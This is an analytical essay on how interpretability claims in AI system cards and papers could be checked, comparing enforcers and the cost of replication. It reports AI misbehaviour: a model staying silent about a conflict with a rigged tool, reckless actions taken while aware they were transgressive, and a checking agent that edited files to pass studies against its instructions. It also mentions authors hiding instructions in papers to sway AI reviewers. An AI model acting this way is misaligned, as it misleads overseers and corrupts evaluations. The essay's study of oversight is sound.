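System cards contain some of the interpretability claims with the most serious consequences, and they do not go through a conference or journal. Anthropic's 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 describes experiments with several interpretability methods as practical tools for investigating behaviour. One investigation began after staff rigged a tool to return 492 for a sum whose answer was 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. NLAs and attribution graphs both suggested that the model had worked out the answer beforehand and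 relied on that. An outsider could build a similar tool and observe the model's behaviour, but could not check the explanation, because the published transcript leaves out part of the instructions and the graph depends on private tools.

Anthropic used interpretability to monitor the training of Claude Mythos Preview. *Section 4b*, part of an independent summary of the model's card, describes a system that sampled transcripts and used SAE features for concepts such as deception, reward hacking and distress. *White-Box Interpretability*, from the same summary, lists some features by number, but readers cannot look them up without the dictionary. The findings came early enough to affect decisions, since *Section 4a* describes a 24-hour period of alignment testing before staff could use the model in agentic tools. Within a day, an outside reviewer could check that a feature's label is reasonable,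 but probably not that a circuit is complete.

The card for Mythos 5 makes a stronger claim. Anthropic writes that the model sometimes takes reckless actions for a user and that interpretability analyses indicate "it is aware that these actions are transgressive". Under the schedule of releases, this is at least a claim about a named concept. To test it, outsiders would need to check whether the same internal signals appear when the model does something permitted or reads about someone else breaking a rule. They cannot observe those signals, although they can see some of the reckless actions through the public interface.

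In the card for Mythos 5.1, a Claude-based investigator used an NLA to look for places where the model's internal state differed from its words. Claude grouped the findings into patterns, such as leaving out a caveat that the model's internal state represented as important, and people reviewed the groups. Anthropic applied this method to transcripts that its monitoring had already flagged as concerning, so the patterns do not show how common the behaviour is. All the activations came from an early snapshot, so even a reviewer with every file from this analysis would not be checking the final model that customers received. Similar models wrote, searched and grouped the descriptions, and they might share the same mistakes.

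It is unclear how much these findings affected the decision to release. Anthropic presents the NLA analysis as a check on whether its alignment assessment is reliable. The company raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", but attributes the change to uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests. A false finding from the NLA could still have made the rest of the assessment look more trustworthy than it was.

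Other developers besides Anthropic also rely on private evidence, and they do so for claims outside interpretability. Simula found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results in the card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and that OpenAI and Google had similar practices. A developer could provide much better evidence for its interpretability findings without revealing any weights. It could repeat the analysis on the final version of the model, publish every NLA description for some staff-written transcripts, and include comparison transcripts in which the model did nothing wrong. It could also state before the analysis what result would delay the launch.

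## Who could enforce release, and who would do the checking

Only someone who can withhold something from authors can enforce a release rule. A conference can withhold acceptance, a funder money, and a regulator permission to sell a model. Each reaches only part of the field, and much influential interpretability work appears on company websites and forums that no outside reviewer controls. Someone also has to open the released files and run them, which takes hours of skilled work for each paper.

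| Possible enforcer | What it controls | What it could demand | How authors could avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conferences and journals | Acceptance; later corrections and retractions | The files for each claim before publication | Submit to a rival, or publish without review |
| Preprint servers | Posting | A declared grade and a working link to the files | Post on another site |
| Funders | This grant and the next one | Release of whatever the grant paid for, wherever it appears | Use other money |
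| Laboratories' own sites | What the company publishes | The company's own version of the schedule | Waive the company's rule |
| Regulators | Fines and, in some proposals, a model's release | Access to the model and records behind a safety claim | Leave the claim out of the safety argument |

### Conferences and journals

A venue has the most power over authors between accepting a paper and publishing it. After publication, it can correct or retract the paper, but these are drastic responses to a missing file.

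The journal *Science* gave up this advantage in 2011, when it began requiring authors to supply data and code to readers who asked for them after publication. Stodden and colleagues tested the policy on a random sample of 204 papers in *An empirical analysis of journal policy effectiveness for computational reproducibility* (2018). They obtained the materials for 44% of the papers and could reproduce the findings of 26%. They judged the policy to be better than no policy, but insufficient.

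*Replicability or reproducibility?* describes how authors avoided the policy. Only 24 of the papers already provided their data and code. For the other 180, Stodden and colleagues wrote to the authors, 26% of whom never replied. Others asked why the team wanted the files, made promises they did not keep or referred the team back to the supplementary material. The requests produced materials for 36% of the 180 papers. An editor who asked before publication would have met the same excuses, but could have held the paper back.

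*PLOS Computational Biology* has a stricter rule, in force since March 2021, that requires authors to share any code that supports a paper unless ethical or legal restrictions prevent it (Cadwallader, Mac Gabhann and colleagues, 2022, *Advancing code sharing in the computational biology community*). Most researchers in the field were already sharing code voluntarily, which probably made the rule easier to introduce. An interpretability venue that copied it would have to decide whether a trade secret counts as a legal restriction, because companies could exempt themselves if it does.

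*Analytical code sharing practices in biomedical research* compares 453 articles from eight journals. Articles were 2.3 times more likely to come with code if the journal required it than if the journal only encouraged it. The journals may differ in other ways, but the result agrees with the evidence on data archiving in evolutionary biology.

Conferences have less time than journals because the meeting date is fixed, but they could still make acceptance conditional on uploading the required files by the deadline for final versions. If the files for a claim were not uploaded by then, the authors would have to weaken the claim or accept a label, as in the schedule of releases.

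### Economics journals that run the code

Some journals in economics and political science employ a data editor, who enforces the journal's data and code policy and tries to reproduce the results of accepted papers. For *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* (2026), the Institute for Replication, which organises reproductions in the social sciences, tested 110 articles that 12 leading journals had published in 2022 and 2023. All 12 journals required authors to share data and code, and most had a data editor. Independent teams could reproduce the published results 85% of the time.

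Earlier attempts in economics went much worse. *A large-scale study on research code quality and execution* cites one by Chang and Li, who used files that authors had deposited with 13 well-regarded journals. *Management Science*, a business journal, introduced a disclosure policy in 2019. For *Reproducibility in Management Science*, Fišar, Greiner and colleagues (2023) had more than 700 reviewers assess nearly 500 of the journal's articles from before and after the change. *New Insights into Reproducibility in Management Science*, an announcement of the same study, gives the rate for articles published before the policy.

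| Papers | Rule | Share that outsiders reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| 67 papers from 13 economics journals (Chang and Li) | Outsiders used whatever authors had deposited | 33%, or 43% with the authors' help |
| *Management Science* before the 2019 policy | Voluntary | 55% of the materials that authors provided |
| *Management Science* under the policy | Disclosure required | 68% of all papers; over 95% where reviewers had the data, hardware and software |
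| 110 papers from 12 journals, 2022–23 | Sharing required, usually with a data editor | 85% |

The rows are not strictly comparable. The Institute for Replication's teams repaired file paths and installed missing software before they counted a failure, and their sample favoured papers with public data. They describe their rate as a possible upper bound. For *Management Science*, the 55% leaves out papers whose authors provided nothing, while the 68% covers every paper, so the policy probably helped by more than the difference between the two figures. The main remaining obstacle was access to data, since reviewers could not get some or all of the dataset for 29% of articles.

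The best evidence on data editors concerns whether authors supplied any materials. In the 12 journals, the share of papers with a folder of replication materials rose from 59% in 2014 to nearly 90% in 2021–23. Where a journal appointed a data editor during this period, much of the improvement came within a year of the appointment. Journals may have made other reforms at the same time, but such a quick rise is hard to explain by a gradual change in researchers' habits.

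Code that runs can still support a fragile conclusion. When the Institute's teams made other reasonable analysis choices, 72% of the statistically significant estimates stayed significant in the same direction, but 45% did when the teams changed how the outcome was measured. Similarly, a data editor who reran a circuit paper's code would not learn whether its score would hold under a different ablation, but would make sure that the files someone else would need to test this existed.

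### Preprint servers

Many researchers read interpretability papers on arXiv, the field's main preprint server, long before a conference has reviewed them. arXiv does not referee papers, but it can set terms for posting them. In October 2026 it began limiting each submitter to two papers a month. Its announcement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, presents the limit as a temporary response to the effects of AI.

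arXiv could also ask researchers submitting interpretability papers to declare the grade of their main claims and link to their files. It could not inspect the files by hand. Times Higher Education reported in November 2026 that arXiv had received 42,152 submissions in October, a record at the time despite the new limit. If moderators spent five minutes on each, they would need about 3,500 hours a month. Software could test whether each link opens and, if it does not, print "no files released" beside the abstract. Even this limited check would be useful, because so many links in published papers don't work.

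A label on preprints would cover the time between posting and publication, which conference rules miss. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) argues that some attacks on neural networks exploit the overlap between features. The preprint was public while the paper was under review, but the project's website promised the code only "upon publication", so readers could cite the results before they could rerun them. Authors can have good reasons to wait, such as the fear that a rival will build on their code first. Other researchers have since reproduced the three core claims in the paper's toy setting and shared their own code.

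Authors who disliked arXiv's terms could post somewhere else, and some already post to arXiv only after publishing elsewhere. Jack Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of whether Claude models can detect changes to their own activations, appeared on Anthropic's website in 2025 but not on arXiv until January 2026, when other researchers could already have been discussing it for months.

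### Funders

A grant condition applies wherever the researcher publishes, so funders can require release even for work that no venue reviews, such as a post on a forum or a personal website. They can hold back the last payment until the files are in an archive, and they can take a broken promise into account when the researcher applies again.

Some money for AI safety research comes from AI companies. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes a fund of more than $10 million that leading AI developers and philanthropic partners set up in late 2023. The Forum, an industry body, chose one group of projects from over 100 proposals. With that much competition, a fund could probably require grantees to release artifacts and still attract enough good applicants.

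A grant condition would have to name the dictionary, the prompts and the record of failed tests. If it required only "code and data", researchers might deposit only some of the material, as happened in biology under the US National Science Foundation's archiving rule.

A funder can also pay for the work it requires, which conferences do not do. If a grant included two weeks' salary for preparing the release, a doctoral student would no longer have to do it unpaid before a deadline. Companies pay for their own research, however, so no outside funder could have required Anthropic to release a dictionary for Claude.

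### Company websites and forums

A company decides what appears on its own website, so it could adopt the release schedule for its research posts but also waive it for the result it most wanted to announce. Outsiders would have to rely on the company's wish to be believed to keep it to the schedule.

That wish can produce serious outside scrutiny. In 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic reported that Claude has a small internal "workspace" of concepts that it can put into words and use in reasoning. Anthropic invited experts to respond and published their full replies. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues), the two named neuroscientists describe several rounds of discussion with the team while the paper was still changing. They had asked whether a concept enters the workspace gradually or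 all at once. The team then added an analysis of ambiguous inputs, in which the workspace quickly settled on one interpretation.

Another commentator, Neel Nanda, leads the language-model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, a competitor of Anthropic. He replicated the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, and accepted that the workspace exists, but he was not convinced of all the finer claims about its properties. One of his results also differed from Anthropic's. Anthropic had tested questions that require an intermediate step, such as naming the capital of the country that makes champagne. It found that, at the relevant layers, swapping the intermediate concept ("France") changed the answer more effectively than swapping the answer itself ("Paris"). On some of the prompts Nanda examined in Qwen, the two swaps worked about equally well.

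These exchanges did much of what peer review does, and Nanda's replication went further than most reviewers do. But Anthropic chose the commentators, and they could not block publication. Nanda's results are also about Qwen, not Claude.

Forums such as LessWrong, where many interpretability researchers post, could ask for a one-line statement of what the author has released. They should be careful about asking for more, because a heavy requirement would discourage the people who check claims by posting short replications and negative results that might never become papers.

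### Regulators

Two laws in force are relevant to large developers' interpretability claims, though neither was written to govern such claims. Articles 91 and 92 of the EU's AI Act let the European Commission demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model and evaluate the model. The Commission may ask for access through a programming interface or by other technical means, including source code. It has been able to enforce these provisions since August 2026. They seem broad enough to cover a test on activations, but the Commission would check whether the developer had complied with the Act or whether the model posed a systemic risk, not whether a research paper was right. It must also protect trade secrets, so the public might learn little more than it would from a confidential review.

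California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, gives officials no comparable right to examine a model. It requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. It also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith. Violations of the law can bring fines of up to $1 million each. If a developer wrote in a system card that its deception feature would catch a dangerous model, and its own records showed otherwise, the state's attorney general might have a case. The developer's statement would have to be about catastrophic risk, and someone would have to know what the records contained.

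Members of the US Congress have proposed three larger measures, none of which had become law by early December 2026. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, compares them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models.

| Law or proposal | Status in December 2026 | What it would let officials examine |
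|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | Documents, and the model itself by technical means |
| California's transparency act | In force | Published risk summaries and reports of incidents |
| FRONTIER Act | Proposed | Models, through federal evaluations, but without binding safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Proposed | Advanced models before release, since each would need approval |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Work inside the company, where government evaluators would be stationed |

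The SAFE AI Act comes closest to providing the access needed to check private models, because an evaluator inside the company could run a feature on new text without removing the weights. Whether evaluators did this would depend on the instructions and staff the regulator gave them. Most of the measures would not begin for 18 months. Under the MONITOR Act, a regulator could ask for the evidence behind an interpretability claim before approving a model if the developer had relied on that claim.

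A developer can avoid this kind of inspection by not relying on interpretability. If regulators penalise developers for unsupported findings but not for reporting none, system cards may contain fewer findings. Regulators could reduce this risk by giving unchecked findings no weight instead of penalising developers for publishing them. They also have little reason to examine an academic paper about GPT-2, however strong its claims, so they cannot replace venues and funders as enforcers.

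### How long a check takes

Most of these enforcers can tell whether files exist. Testing a claim takes much longer. The best estimate of how long comes from Bai and colleagues, three of whom assessed the 30 interpretability studies by hand to evaluate their automated checker, MechEvalAgent. They used the checker's lists of questions, reran the code and tested whether the findings held for new models or data. This took an average of 2.2 hours per study, and often more than 3.35 hours for human-written repositories. MechEvalAgent usually needed under half an hour for the studies produced by AI agents and about an hour for the human ones.

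| Who found the problem | Number of problems |
|---|---|
| Both the human experts and MechEvalAgent | 67 |
| Only the human experts | 20 |
| Only MechEvalAgent | 51 |

MechEvalAgent found 67 of the 87 problems that the experts had found. If all 51 of its additional findings were real, there were 138 problems in total, of which the experts found 63% and the software 86%. That is a big assumption, because although the experts rated the software's reports above 4.7 out of 5, they had helped to build it, and only one of them judged each study. A test with at least two outside experts per study would give a more reliable figure.

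People and software tended to find different faults. In a published project on erasing concepts from language models, MechEvalAgent found that the repository lacked the code for two of the paper's analyses, including its tests of resistance to attack. In an AI-written study of how a model recognises unanswerable questions, it flagged that removing the supposed circuit had only 0.73 times the effect of removing random components. The human expert wrote only that the study lacked justification. But only a human noticed that another AI-written report presented a neuron's score on a single translation task as the average for the whole study.

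The software needs the files to check studies fairly and thoroughly. When it could not see or run the code, its verdicts matched the experts' far less often, and it tended to fail too many studies. A venue that ran such a tool on papers without artifacts would wrongly fault many authors.

Even with the files, a venue could not leave the checking to software. In early runs of MechEvalAgent, the agent sometimes edited the authors' files to justify a pass, against its instructions. Bai and colleagues responded by restricting its access and tracking every change. They also mention that some authors have hidden instructions in their papers to raise their scores from AI reviewers. MechEvalAgent runs on Claude Code, an Anthropic product, so a venue would want a different model to check Anthropic's claims.

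For a conference with 200 interpretability papers, checking them all by hand at 3.35 hours each would take 670 hours, or about 17 weeks of full-time work. The software would need about 200 hours of running time, which the conference could spread over many machines. People could then concentrate on the problems it reported. Large models would add hardware costs.

These hours are enough for a rerun and a few extra tests, but not a thorough investigation. The Institute for Replication's teams, who also tried other ways of analysing the data, spent an average of 13 active days on each paper, with wide variation. No venue could do this for every paper. The grade of a claim could therefore determine how much checking it receives as well as how much its authors release. An automatic test that the files open would be enough for an exploratory observation. A causal claim could get an automated rerun,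 and a team could spend days checking a claim to have found a complete circuit.

### Who would do the work

Researchers have few reasons to spend 13 days checking someone else's result. A member of the team that retested the Mary and John circuit said that reimplementing other people's experiments exactly takes a lot of time and often brings little reward. He did it mainly because he was already building a software library.

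The Institute for Replication gets around this partly by making the work sociable. It holds one-day "replication games". About three weeks beforehand, each small team chooses a paper from a shortlist of about five in its subfield. Only 3.6% of teams said they had picked a paper because they doubted its main results. More experienced teams found lower rates of robustness, probably because they were better at spotting weaknesses, so a games day for beginners might miss some fragile results. Interpretability conferences could hold similar events using small open models.

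In AI safety, the nearest equivalent is Second Look Research, a small group that replicates published studies and releases the code. *Summer AI safety opportunities at UChicago XLab* lists its 2026 fellowship as one of two summer programmes at the University of Chicago's Existential Risk Laboratory. Fellows ran into many of the problems a release rule is meant to prevent, including unreleased code, incomplete code and settings that differed from those in the paper. They also found that writing up a result could take longer than the programming.

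One of the fellowship's projects, *Internal state control is a general property of LLMs*, tested a result from Lindsey's introspection study. Lindsey had asked Claude models to copy out a sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, or while not thinking about it. The concept was more strongly present in the activations in the first case. To measure this, the fellows built a direction *c* for each word, by taking the activations just before a model's answer to "Tell me about" that word and subtracting the average for the other words. They then computed

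similarity = (c · x) / (‖c‖ ‖x‖),

where *x* is the list of activations while the model copies the sentence.

The fellows replicated the effect in all 14 open models they tried, which ranged from 0.3 billion to 235 billion parameters. In the Gemma models, a few very large activations swamped the measurement until the fellows subtracted the average activation. They saw no clear trend with size, and because even the smallest models had the ability, they doubted that it involved any kind of self-reflection. They also noted that they could not tell exactly which baseline measure Lindsey had used in some figures, and released code would have settled this.

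Another part of Lindsey's study has replicated less well on open models. Lindsey added a concept to a model's activations and asked whether the model detected anything. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B*, a forum post, found no case that met Lindsey's strict definition across a range of strengths and layers. The post cites Lederman and Mahowald, who found that large open models can detect that something is wrong without identifying the concept. Claude may differ from these models, or the replications may have missed a detail of the method. Outsiders cannot tell which, because they cannot run the experiment on Claude's activations.

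Second Look also plans to rerun replicated experiments whenever a new model comes out. It expects most reruns to cost no more than $5,000 and will start with one part-time undergraduate. Reruns are cheap because the group already has working code, so each released artifact lowers the cost of every later check. Some experiments will be harder to repeat because a new model's training data may include descriptions of them. However, Second Look chooses its own targets, has no power over authors, and cannot make a company hand over a missing file.

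Lan and colleagues want to spread the checking across the whole field through what they call continuous reviewing. On their proposed platform, researchers could post a failed replication, a small correction or a half-finished experiment at any time and link it to the relevant claim. Contributors would receive public credit, and reviewers could remain anonymous. The platform would also record how claims depend on one another. If someone refuted an assumption, the platform would mark the claims built on that assumption as doubtful and alert the people following them. Over time, researchers would turn the most useful tests into shared guidelines.

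Such a record would help venues, because reviewers in a single round cannot consider a replication that appears a year later. It would also keep criticism that now gets lost in chat servers. But the platform does not yet have users, and Lan and colleagues list enforcement as an unsolved problem. They also worry about stifling new ideas and about how much computing it would take to check the largest models. Nobody would have to answer questions posted on the platform, so researchers who made a weak claim could ignore questions about it.

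### Reaching academic and company work

Funders and conferences together would cover most of the academic work that matters. Funders could start first, because a single fund can add a release condition without waiting for the others, whereas a single conference that did so might lose papers to its rivals. Once funded researchers routinely prepared their files, conferences would be asking for something that many authors already had. A shared checking service, with software for the reruns and paid replicators for the strongest claims, would save each conference from building its own. Funders are the natural source of money for it, though a service that checked company claims should not depend on those companies for most of its budget.

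When a company uses an interpretability claim to help justify releasing a model, the only enforcer listed here that could require a test of the claim is a regulator with access to the model. EU regulators probably already have the legal power to do this, but they would need staff who know how to test a feature. US federal officials would need to get that power from one of the pending proposals or something similar.

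That leaves strong claims that appear on company websites and that no regulator relies on. Conferences have some indirect influence over these because they can require authors who build on such a claim to state that nobody outside the company has checked it. Companies would still be free to refuse outside checks, but one that wanted its findings cited without that statement could invite a competitor to replicate them, as Anthropic did, and let an outside body choose the competitor.
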